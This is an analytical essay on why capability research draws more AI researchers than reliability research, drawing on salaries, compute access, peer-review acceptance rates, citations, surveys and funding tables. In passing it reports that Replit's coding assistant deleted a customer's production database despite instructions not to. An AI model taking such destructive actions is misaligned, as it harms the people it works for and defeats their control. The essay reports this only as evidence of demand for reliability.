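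The clearest sign that capability research pays more is the $850,000 maximum salary Anthropic advertised for a pretraining job in June, compared with $500,000 for an alignment job in March. But in January Anthropic had advertised what appears to be the same pretraining job with a maximum of only $425,000. The company may have changed its salary ranges between March and June, in which case the alignment figure is out of date. The wider range may also cover more levels of seniority, since Anthropic says in another pretraining advertisement with the same range that the experience required depends on the level of the job. If capability research does have a higher maximum, the difference matters most to senior researchers and least to new graduates.

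The advertised salary ranges also leave out equity. Both companies offer it, and it can be worth more than the salary, but neither advertises how much it gives. A lab could advertise the same salary for everyone while giving its capability researchers far more shares. These few advertisements rule out a large general difference in advertised starting pay at the two companies, but not a difference in total pay.

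Capability posts don't clearly pay more, which is a little surprising because frontier labs often keep capability results secret and should have to offer a compensating differential. Anthropic lists contributions to papers, blog posts and talks among the typical work of its alignment team, whereas OpenAI's advertisement for its training team does not mention publication. Candidates may care less about publishing than Stern's biologists did, or capability research may have other attractions that make up for secrecy, such as the chance to build a model that millions of people will use.

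### The gap between frontier labs and other employers

Salaries elsewhere are much lower. In 2023 the median starting salary for new doctorates in computing research was $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia, according to the National Academies. The academic figure covers nine months. Someone who found summer funding at the same monthly rate would earn about $147,000 for the full year. Even if that grew by 5% a year, it would reach about $170,000 by 2026, which is $125,000 less than the lowest salary in the table of lab advertisements.

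Ordinary industry pay was also much closer to academic pay than to these lab salaries. At one leading public university, doctoral graduates of 2022 started on an average of $167,231, with a signing bonus of $49,914. Assistant professors in the same department averaged $142,443 for nine months, or about $190,000 for a full year. The National Academies treat reports of $500,000 salaries as outliers for people with extremely specialised skills. This year, five of the eight advertisements above list a maximum of at least $500,000, and another two reach $445,000.

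The largest pay gap is between frontier labs and other employers. It affects both capability and reliability research, since a professor who works on faster training methods gives up a lab salary just as a professor of formal verification does. The gap discourages reliability research more than capability research only if a larger share of reliability research takes place outside the labs.

How much of an obstacle pay is to a career in safety research depends on which jobs count as safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 technical safety staff, of whom about 85, or 14%, work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. On that count, most people who want to do safety research full time have to look for work elsewhere, probably for less pay. But if the field also includes the 500 or more people whom Arb Research counts in iterative alignment, most of them in company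 teams, about half of the jobs are at companies, and pay would be a much smaller obstacle.

People who hire for government told the National Academies that industry salaries often made it harder to hire people with computing doctorates. Academics reported similar trouble, especially at less prestigious institutions and in subjects such as AI. This testimony doesn't measure how graduates respond to pay, and the National Academies conclude that the effect of rising industry salaries on career preferences remains unclear.

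### Computing power and unreleased models

An employer also determines which experiments a researcher can run, because it supplies the chips. Training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, so the training time is 6 × parameters × tokens, divided by the number of operations the chips can perform each second.

A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about three and a half days. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens requires 50,000 times as much computation, which would take the same processor 475 years. A university group with eight such processors would take 59 years, while a company with 10,000 could finish in 17 days if they all worked at full efficiency.

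A researcher who wants to study training at the largest scale has few possible employers. Anthropic's job advertisement for pretraining mentions spreading computing jobs across thousands of processors. OpenAI's training team looks for people who have already contributed to major training runs, most of whom must have gained that experience at a company. Someone who goes to work at a university first may find it harder to join such a team later.

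Reliability research varies more in the equipment and access it needs. A researcher can prove properties of a small network or develop theory on modest equipment, and can study the internals of a large model if its developer has released the parameters. But outsiders can test a model before its release only with the company's permission. OpenAI's agent safety team trains frontier models and learns from records of real incidents, and Anthropic's alignment team assesses models before the company deploys them. A graduate who cares about these problems would therefore have a strong reason to join a lab even if it paid only a university salary.

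Access to computing power thus draws both kinds of researchers into companies. At universities, a shortage of it could favour reliability research. An academic who can't afford to train a competitive model can still find faults in somebody else's, which may be partly why so many of the new safety papers come from outside the specialist safety organisations. But safety has also become more fashionable and better known since 2023, and the paper counts can't separate these causes.

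*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) shows that people and computing power have both shifted towards industry. About 21% of new AI doctorates went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose to eight times its 2006 level. By 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. These figures fit the idea that researchers move to where the computing power is, but rising salaries and a growing number of company jobs could also explain the shift. The 62% in the 2024 Taulbee figures suggests that the share going to industry has stopped climbing, although the two sources may count AI doctorates differently.

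Measuring the effect of computing power alone requires cases where researchers get more of it but their pay stays the same. One could compare academics who narrowly won a grant of computing time with those who narrowly missed one, and see which group was more likely to leave for a company or change topic.

### Which posts are open, and who can take them?

If a lab has 45 openings in capability research and 5 in reliability research, all at the same pay, and 50 equally able graduates apply, it will hire 5 reliability researchers whether 5 or 20 of the applicants prefer that work. If 20 do, 15 of them will miss out. Tell­ing a shortage of posts from a lack of interest therefore requires knowing how many qualified people apply for each kind of post.

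Companies don't publish how many of their research jobs are in capability and how many are in reliability. OpenAI listed 785 open jobs in September 2026, but they include sales, data centres and robotics, so the total is a poor measure of openings for researchers. At least eight were in agent post-training. Sorting research jobs by aim would also be difficult. For example, OpenAI's RL Capabilities team advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* to advance both alignment and capabilities.

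Safety teams make up a small share of company staff, which is indirect evidence of where graduates find jobs. If new posts follow the same pattern, a graduate who applies to a lab without a strong preference is much more likely to end up in capability research. This could produce a large imbalance even with equal pay and no prejudice against reliability research.

The advertisements do not suggest that reliability teams demand rarer qualifications. OpenAI's agent safety team accepts people with no earlier work on safety or alignment if they are strong in engineering or applied research. Anthropic asks alignment applicants for significant engineering experience, some contribution to AI research and some familiarity with safety. An experienced capability researcher could meet most of these requirements, so moving into safety within the industry looks fairly easy. But this also means new graduates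 who specialised in safety have to compete with people who have spent years training large models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026), with pay starting at $350,000, is for people well beyond the graduate stage.

Visa rules limit many graduates' choice of jobs. In 2025, students from abroad earned 64% of American computer science doctorates for which residency status was known, according to the Computing Research Association. The National Academies note that these graduates can't take government jobs that require citizenship, and that work visa quotas and fees hinder start-ups and small firms more than large companies. Anthropic, by contrast, sponsors visas for many posts and employs an immigration lawyer.

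Visa rules probably push foreign graduates towards large companies. This may harm reliability research more than capability research, because many of the employers that specialise in safety are small and some are part of a government. Universities remain an option, partly because they are exempt from the annual quota on the main American work visa. Once a foreign graduate has joined a large lab, though, visa rules give no obvious reason to prefer one kind of research over the other.

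Job security is harder to rank. The National Academies find that academic pay is steadier than industry pay, which rises and falls with booms and busts. OpenAI's training post is "at-will", so the company can end it at any time, and OpenAI reserves the right to change the salary. A tenured professor has far more protection, but few new graduates get onto the tenure track, and a postdoctoral contract runs out after a few years. Unemployment is a small risk for either group. Only 11 of the 1,515 American doctorate recipients with a known outcome in 2025 were out of work, so most could probably risk turning down a first offer to wait for a job closer to their interests.

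## Does capability work earn more recognition?

Progress is easier to measure in capability research, and highly cited machine learning papers almost always stress performance. But reviewers at leading conferences don't appear to reject reliability papers much more often, and articles on AI safety are cited more than AI articles in general. Recognition probably steers researchers in both fields towards fashionable topics and measurable results more than it keeps them out of reliability research.

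### The benchmark argument

Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two projects. The first aims to raise a model's benchmark score from 70% to 75%. The student needs about 1,250 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a computer can get through them quickly. The result is one number that anyone can compare with the previous best.

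The second project aims to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the student needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Reviewers must then decide whether the tests resembled real use. A mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem, but it can take months, and there is no common scale for comparing proofs about different specifications. For example, nobody can easily say whether proving that an image classifier ignores tiny changes to a picture is better than proving that a robot arm never enters a forbidden area.

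According to this argument, higher scores also advance careers. Reviewers with several papers to read can quickly understand a higher score, and hiring committees can quickly understand a list of accepted papers. Researchers who need publications and jobs therefore choose projects that raise scores. Those who succeed become professors, and their students inherit the topic, the laboratory and its grants. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes this as a feedback loop in which too much emphasis on performance leads later researchers to pursue performance too.

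Each step is plausible, but the argument doesn't clearly separate capability from reliability. Many reliability projects also produce a score, such as the share of attacks that succeed against a model. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics suggests that reliability researchers have adapted to the same system. The argument may therefore explain the choice of topics within reliability research better than the choice between reliability and capability. It implies that researchers will write many papers on attacks and defences, and few on proofs or on systems in everyday use, where results are slow and hard to rank.

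### What highly cited papers emphasise

The best-known evidence on the field's values predates the recent growth in safety research. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a property of the research as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two mentioned that the work might have negative effects.

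Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their sentence-level decisions, but agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained (a kappa of 0.45). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but at 96%, performance is almost certainly the dominant value.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains no rarely cited papers. If 96% of rarely cited papers also stress performance, stressing it does not earn extra citations. Performance is also not always a capability value. A paper on defending a model against attacks will report how well the model performs under attack, and generalisation to new data is close to robustness.

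*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar scheme to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Computer vision and other AI subfields emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in operating systems and computer architecture also emphasised performance, so this emphasis is not unique to machine learning. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automated methods favour values that are easy to spot, which may inflate the figure for performance. Jiang and colleagues left the link between values and citations for later work, so neither study shows that emphasising performance brings more recognition.

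*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes data as the most under-valued and "de-glamorised" part of AI. It draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, who worked in areas such as cancer detection and lending. It also describes data cascades, in which early problems with data compound and cause trouble later.

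Data work, like much reliability research, is hard to get credit for because success often means that something didn't happen, such as a model making a wrong diagnosis. But the comparison is imperfect because better data improves capability as well as reliability. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed were also building applications, and may face different pressures from academics choosing a research topic.

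Data has since become a much more popular subject for papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that submissions to ICLR's datasets and benchmarks area grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while total submissions grew by about 160%. The area's acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Introducing a new dataset is a more visible achievement than the routine work of cleaning data, so this growth doesn't mean that cleaning has gained prestige.

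### Do reviewers prefer capability papers?

ICLR is unusually easy to study because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Xu and colleagues analysed 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and calculated an acceptance rate for each of 146 topics. The overall rate was 30.4%, and topic rates ranged from 18.3% for a topic labelled "recognition" to 46.0% for radiance fields, which are used to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

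Topic also helped predict acceptance among papers with similar reviewer scores. In 2026, for papers averaging about 5 out of 10, the median difference in acceptance rate between pairs of topics was about 6 percentage points. This gap could reflect prejudice, differences in how communities use the scoring scale, or differences in quality that the scores missed.

Papers on new topics were generally accepted more often than papers on old ones. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. In 2025 ICLR accepted an average of 40.5% of papers on the new topics and 27.5% on the old ones. In 2026 the averages were 32.5% and 24.6%. The table shows some of these topics, sorted here by their main aim.

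| Topic | Main aim | Submissions, 2025 | Accepted, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling (more computation per answer) | Capability | 34 | 55.9% | 323 | 37.5% |
| Mathematical reasoning | Capability | 85 | 38.8% | 327 | 31.2% |
| Language-model agents | Capability | 107 | 29.9% | 318 | 26.1% |
| Hallucination mitigation | Reliability | 39 | 41.0% | 108 | 28.7% |
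| Language models as judges | Both | 72 | 41.7% | 230 | 29.1% |
| Graph neural networks | Capability, older | 416 | 28.6% | 444 | 19.8% |
| Convolutional networks | Capability, older | 165 | 20.6% | 168 | 16.1% |

Hallucination mitigation, which tries to stop models from making things up, is the clearest reliability topic among the ten new topics. Its 2025 acceptance rate of 41.0% almost matched the 40.3% average for the eight new capability topics. In 2026 it fell behind, with 28.7% against 33.4%, but with 108 submissions the gap is only about five papers and could easily be chance. These rates show no sign of a large penalty for working on hallucination mitigation, though one topic can't represent all reliability research. A researcher who switched to it from graph neural networks would have moved to a topic with a higher acceptance rate.

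Submissions on test-time scaling rose almost tenfold after ICLR accepted more than half of the first small group. The high acceptance rate may have attracted researchers, or general excitement about the topic may have caused both the high acceptance rate and the rise in submissions. If researchers do choose topics by acceptance rate, they will move towards whatever is new, including new reliability topics.

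Reviewers also seem willing to accept work without a benchmark score. According to *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), human reviewers accepted 50% of ICLR 2024 papers on learning theory, compared with 31% on optimisation and 32% on robotics. Learning theory is not formal verification, but both rely on proofs, and the high rate suggests that reviewers can value that kind of work.

The evidence on ICLR's area for societal questions is less consistent. *From Replication to Redesign* reports that the area's acceptance rate in 2024 was 30%, close to the conference's usual rate. But Xu and colleagues list "Societal/Fairness" among the three areas with the largest disadvantages that year, and warn that the area labels were ambiguous.

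These rates cover only submitted papers. If researchers expected reviewers to dislike reliability work, perhaps only those with unusually strong results would submit it, and its acceptance rate could look normal even if reviewers were prejudiced against it. Detecting this would require comparing how reviewers judge papers of equal quality on different topics, which the ICLR records don't allow.

Reviewing is also so unpredictable that a better score does not guarantee acceptance. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that reviewers differ in how they combine their ratings on separate criteria. In a simplified simulation of ICLR reviewing, 16% of decisions changed when every reviewer combined the ratings in the same way. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, examined more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that clearer writing and earlier submission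 were associated with higher acceptance rates.

An author's employer seems to matter slightly too. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compares ICLR papers that had the same scores and were close to the acceptance threshold. Those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. This could slightly disadvantage people at little-known safety organisations, but the difference is far too small to explain the imbalance between the two fields.

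Conference organisers may be able to reduce bias against unusual work. Xu and colleagues describe how ACL, a leading conference on language processing, matched reviewers to types of contribution in 2023. Non-mainstream contributions had previously been at a disadvantage, but that year they did slightly better than mainstream ones. The organisers did not run an experiment, so the change could have had other causes.

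### Conference areas, specialist venues and prizes

Reliability researchers can publish at the same major conferences as capability researchers. *InnoEval* (2026) lists the subject areas of two of them. ICLR 2025 had one area for interpretability and explainable AI and another for alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. NeurIPS 2025 grouped interpretability, fairness and safety under the social and economic aspects of machine learning. A separate area can help a paper reach reviewers who understand it, but does not by itself make the work prestigious.

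Specialist venues matter more for research on fairness and accountability. Silva describes three conferences on ethics and society, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, as the main venues for that research, whereas mainstream conferences publish most technical safety work. The three specialist conferences supplied only 2.5% of the papers in Silva's ten-conference sample. Formal verification also has long-established conferences, such as Computer Aided Verification. A machine learning department may value a paper there less than one at NeurIPS, which could discourage a student who hopes to be hired by that department.

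Reliability papers also win major prizes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a study of why safety training is easy to undo, won one of the three outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2025. Safety papers made up 6.1% of papers at the three leading conferences that year. If every paper had had the same chance of winning, the probability of at least one safety paper among the three winners would have been about 17%. The award is weak evidence that judges favour safety, though it shows that they were willing to reward safety work. A proper test would classify every award over many years and compare reliability's share of prizes with its share of papers.

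There appears to be no comparable study of hiring committees, although their judgement matters most to a career. A committee might count a safety paper at ICLR the same as any other ICLR paper, or it might prefer candidates whose subject attracts large grants and many students.

### Why do safety articles receive more citations?

Citation counts seem to contradict the idea that capability work earns more recognition. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. For 2018 to 2023, ETO reported averages of 28 and 16. Safety articles went from about 2.1 times the AI average to 1.75 times, which is still a substantial advantage.

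ETO defines safety broadly enough to include subjects such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, which had large literatures before most researchers had heard of AI alignment. Its AI total also includes many routine applications. A machine learning student is more likely to be choosing between a safety paper and a capability paper for the same conference, and the ETO averages don't show which would attract more citations.

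A small share of heavily cited articles also raises the average. In ETO's newer tables, American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations. A second table, which appears to cover the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, includes 1,643 American articles averaging 235.3 citations. These make up 14% of the American articles but received about two-thirds of the citations. The other 86% average about 18 each, but that figure can't be compared directly with the average of 16 for AI as a whole, which includes AI's own most-cited articles. Comparing medians would be fairer.

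Nationality explains some of the difference. American authors contributed to 40% of the safety articles in ETO's first edition but only 18% of AI articles, and to 36% of the most-cited AI articles. AI articles average 16 citations overall. If those with American authors average twice that, the rest average about 12.5. Raising the American share of AI articles to 40% would then raise the overall average to about 20, so nationality would account for about 4 of the 17 extra citations per safety article.

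The growth of safety research lowers its average citation count because more of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. But growth also raises the counts of early articles, because more later articles can cite them. ETO's growth figures imply that for every 100 articles published in 2017, there were 415 in safety and 221 in AI as a whole in 2022. If each 2022 article cited ten articles from its own field's 2017 output, the early safety articles would gain about 42 citations each and the early AI articles about 22. Growth alone could produce a gap about as large as the one ETO found, even if nobody thought the safety articles were better.

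The citations are also unevenly spread among employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major American academic institutions it tracks. Researchers at these companies may do better work, or they may benefit from famous employers and access to the latest models. The figures give a student who wants recognition for reliability research a reason to join a frontier lab, but not to switch to capability research.

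Citation data therefore don't show that safety research is more prestigious. They do make it difficult to argue that other researchers ignore it.

### What researchers say they want

Most machine learning researchers say that society should give safety research a higher priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of the 1,329 who answered the question about safety in 2023, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% from an earlier survey and cites a figure of 47% from 2016.

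These answers are consistent with a field in which most people work on subjects other than safety. The question was about society's priorities, not the respondents' own plans, and it did not cover how much more safety research they wanted. In 2023, safety papers made up 1.5% of the total at the three leading conferences. If the 70% wanted only to double that share, 97% of papers could still be about other subjects. Researchers may also hope that someone else will do the extra work.

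Differing definitions can explain part of the gap between what people say and what they publish. Grace and colleagues' older wording defined safety research as work primarily aimed at minimising the risks of AI, and gave formal verification as an example. Someone who proves properties of small neural networks might therefore describe themselves as a safety researcher in the survey, yet be left out of a publication count limited to advanced systems. The 2021 survey used a broad definition that included making systems more robust and trustworthy. Wording seems to matter less for the level of support, since Grace and colleagues tried two definitions and found no significant difference between the answers.

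Respondents may also have endorsed safety without meaning it, since doing so in a questionnaire commits them to nothing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, that used a less leading question. It asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%.

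Support for safety research is therefore broad, but it seldom reflects the respondent's greatest worry. Worries about reliability in the wider sense were more common. Another 4% named poor performance, such as hallucinations, and 3.8% named the difficulty of understanding how models work. Together with alignment and control, these worries account for up to 12% of respondents, because some people may have named more than one. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the earlier survey because its organisers focus on existential risk and asked for predictions about it. Their own survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, so it may not represent the field well either.

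Changing opinions probably did not drive the growth in safety papers. Support was 68% in the 2019 survey and 70% in 2023, while safety's share of conference papers rose more than fourfold and has climbed much further since. Most researchers already approved of safety research before many of them published any. Possible causes of the growth include new funding, better access to capable models and new problems to work on.

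The recognition explanation, that incentives held these researchers back, could be true. But if reviewers were the main obstacle, reliability topics should have much lower acceptance rates, and the ICLR figures don't show that. Any remaining effect of recognition would more likely come from hiring, promotion and standing within a department. One test would be to follow professors for several years before and after they receive tenure. If fear for their careers had kept them out of reliability research, they should move into it after tenure at a higher rate than similar professors still waiting for a decision.

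## Who pays for research, and why does less money go to reliability?

Companies, philanthropic donors and governments pay for reliability research. Companies have a reason to spend too little on it. Customers pay for some kinds of dependability, but much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company. Donors and governments make up part of the difference. Their spending on AI safety has grown quickly, but a few donors supply most of it, and many grants last only a year or two. The evidence is mainly economic models and records of who gave what, which don't show how many researchers chose capability research because of money.

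### Benefits that a company cannot collect

Suppose a company is considering two projects, one in capability research and one in reliability research. Each costs $4 million and is worth $10 million in total to the company, its customers and outsiders. The company expects to collect 60% of the capability project's value but only 30% of the reliability project's. These numbers are invented.

| | Capability project | Reliability project |
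|---|---|---|
| Value to everyone | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Net benefit to everyone | $6 million | $6 million |
| Share the company collects | 60% | 30% |
| Company's income | $6 million | $3 million |
| Company's result | $2 million profit | $1 million loss |

The projects are equally worthwhile, but the company funds only the capability project. A company that cares only about profit funds a project with value V and cost C if the share s of the value that it collects satisfies sV > C. Here, it would have to collect more than 40%. A grant of slightly over $1 million would make the reliability project profitable. If each project cost $2.5 million instead, both would be profitable, but the profit would be $3.5 million for capability and only $0.5 million for reliability, so a company with one free research team would still choose capability.

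The argument depends on companies collecting a smaller share of the value of reliability research than of capability research. One reason to expect this is that many AI failures harm people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Competitors also benefit from safety research they did not pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research underfunded. Because frontier labs tend to publish safety findings and keep capability results secret, rivals may learn more from their safety work.

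But capability research has spillovers too. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that innovation in general returns about twice as much to society as to the innovator. That estimate does not separate capability from reliability, so the 60% and 30% in the example are still guesses.

Economists have studied similar biases in other industries. In the model in *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), companies favour inventions whose social value they can capture, as in the example above. They also race towards easy but less valuable inventions, because a rival might make them first.

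Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) illustrate how companies race to innovate in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, using a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, since a partly immunised population needs less treatment and fewer people seek a vaccine against a treatable disease. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total value of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the treatment first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But the treatment is quicker to develop, and as more companies compete, each gains more from being first with either product, so competition can draw them towards the treatment.

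Bryan and colleagues applied this model to the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic and estimated that the best allocation would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines. Most of that gap disappeared when they assumed that companies earned the full social value of their inventions. For vaccines, then, companies' inability to collect that value mattered more than racing.

Racing would favour capability research only if reliability research is slower but more valuable, as vaccines were. There is some reason to think it is slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals.

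Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a different problem, which arises even if innovators collect the full value of their work. Suppose two researchers can choose between problems worth 10 and 6. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance. If they split up, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If both choose the more valuable problem, it is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. But each then expects half of 7.5, or 3.75, which is more than the 3 they would expect from working alone on the other problem, so both choose the more valuable one.

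This model assumes that innovators collect the same share of the value in every area, so it doesn't support the different shares (60% and 30%) in the first example. It predicts overcrowding wherever the expected rewards are highest, so it doesn't always predict too much capability research. A fashionable reliability topic could be overcrowded too.

### What customers pay for

Customers already have good reasons to pay for dependable AI, so a company that can prevent failures has something to sell. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. It also describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to.

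Businesses that use AI agents do spend money on reliability. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in use or on trial. Reliability was their biggest development challenge, and teams gave up some capability for more control. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The survey probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, but it shows demand for reliability. But much of the money pays for human checking and simpler designs rather than research to make the underlying models more dependable.

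*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines whether this demand reaches the company that makes the model. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one supplier sells access to its AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that need a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

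The supplier, by contrast, may spend too little, because its work helps every business but it receives only a share of the benefit. Under subscription fees, that share equals its bargaining power φ, which runs from 0 to 1. If n examples of safety data are worth n^ρ to the businesses, the supplier collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as many examples as would be best for the industry, provided the businesses also do some training themselves. With φ and ρ both at one half, it collects a quarter as many.

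Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more training data, so the model is about faults such as toxic replies and bad advice. The market pays for some reliability research on these faults, though perhaps not enough.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 recent models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured consistency, resistance to ordinary disruptions, and how well a model predicts its own failures, but did not test alignment or resistance to deliberate attacks. The slow progress may mean that companies spent too little on reliability, or that it is harder to improve than capability.

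### What buyers can and cannot observe

Buyers will pay extra for reliability only if there is some evidence of it. Frequent mistakes are easy to notice, but even agents that make them equally often can differ in important ways that a benchmark score doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, calculating the success rate p for each task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but the second is much easier to use because the buyer can learn which tasks to avoid.

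Rare failures are hard for buyers to notice. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 uses and another once in 10,000. After 100 uses each, about 90% of the first system's buyers and 99% of the second's will have seen no failure. Few buyers could tell from experience that one system is ten times as reliable, so the company that made the better one would struggle to charge more for it.

Trustworthy information can help people choose better AI systems. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people could make a series of decisions themselves or hand each one to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even participants with full information, however, gave only about 58% of decisions to systems that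 were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating every decision.

No current test can settle whether a highly capable model would still follow its developer's intentions in situations unlike any it has encountered, so a company that spent heavily on this problem could not prove to buyers that it had succeeded. Customers are therefore likely to pay for fewer everyday errors and for measured resistance to attack, but much less likely to pay for basic research on alignment. They also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, unless liability, insurance or regulation makes that harm costly to them.

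### What companies, donors and governments spend

Staff numbers give a rough idea of what companies spend on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 85 technical safety staff at three frontier labs. If each earned $400,000, a typical advertised salary, their pay would total $34 million a year. Including the 500 people whom Arb Research counts in iterative alignment, at the same salary, would bring the total to about $234 million. These figures leave out equity and computing power, which could cost more than the salaries.

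Capability research almost certainly gets more money than reliability research, since safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research examined. Including spending on data centres would exaggerate the difference, because data centres also serve paying customers.

Companies also support outside researchers, but the support is not always cash and does not always last. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It named its most recent grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding the fund down.

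Manifund, which also makes grants, tracks the main philanthropic funders. The table shows its figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
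| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
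| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Yes |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is mostly planned spending. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, plans to spend its $1 billion on catastrophic risks in general. Its public lists showed only $287 million in grants so far that year, though they omit some large ones. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Its programme also covers biological and computer security.

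Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which includes training and events. Only part of this money pays for reliability research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the funder's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at only about $12 million. Transformer is a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. The two figures cover such different activities that comparing them can't show how fast research funding grew.

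A researcher without contacts can apply for only a small part of the money in the table. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving also invites applications for particular purposes, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research.

Government money is spread over several smaller programmes. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on machine learning systems with strong safety guarantees in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). In June 2024, it announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each (Cooper, 2024). Private donors were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for it. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived.

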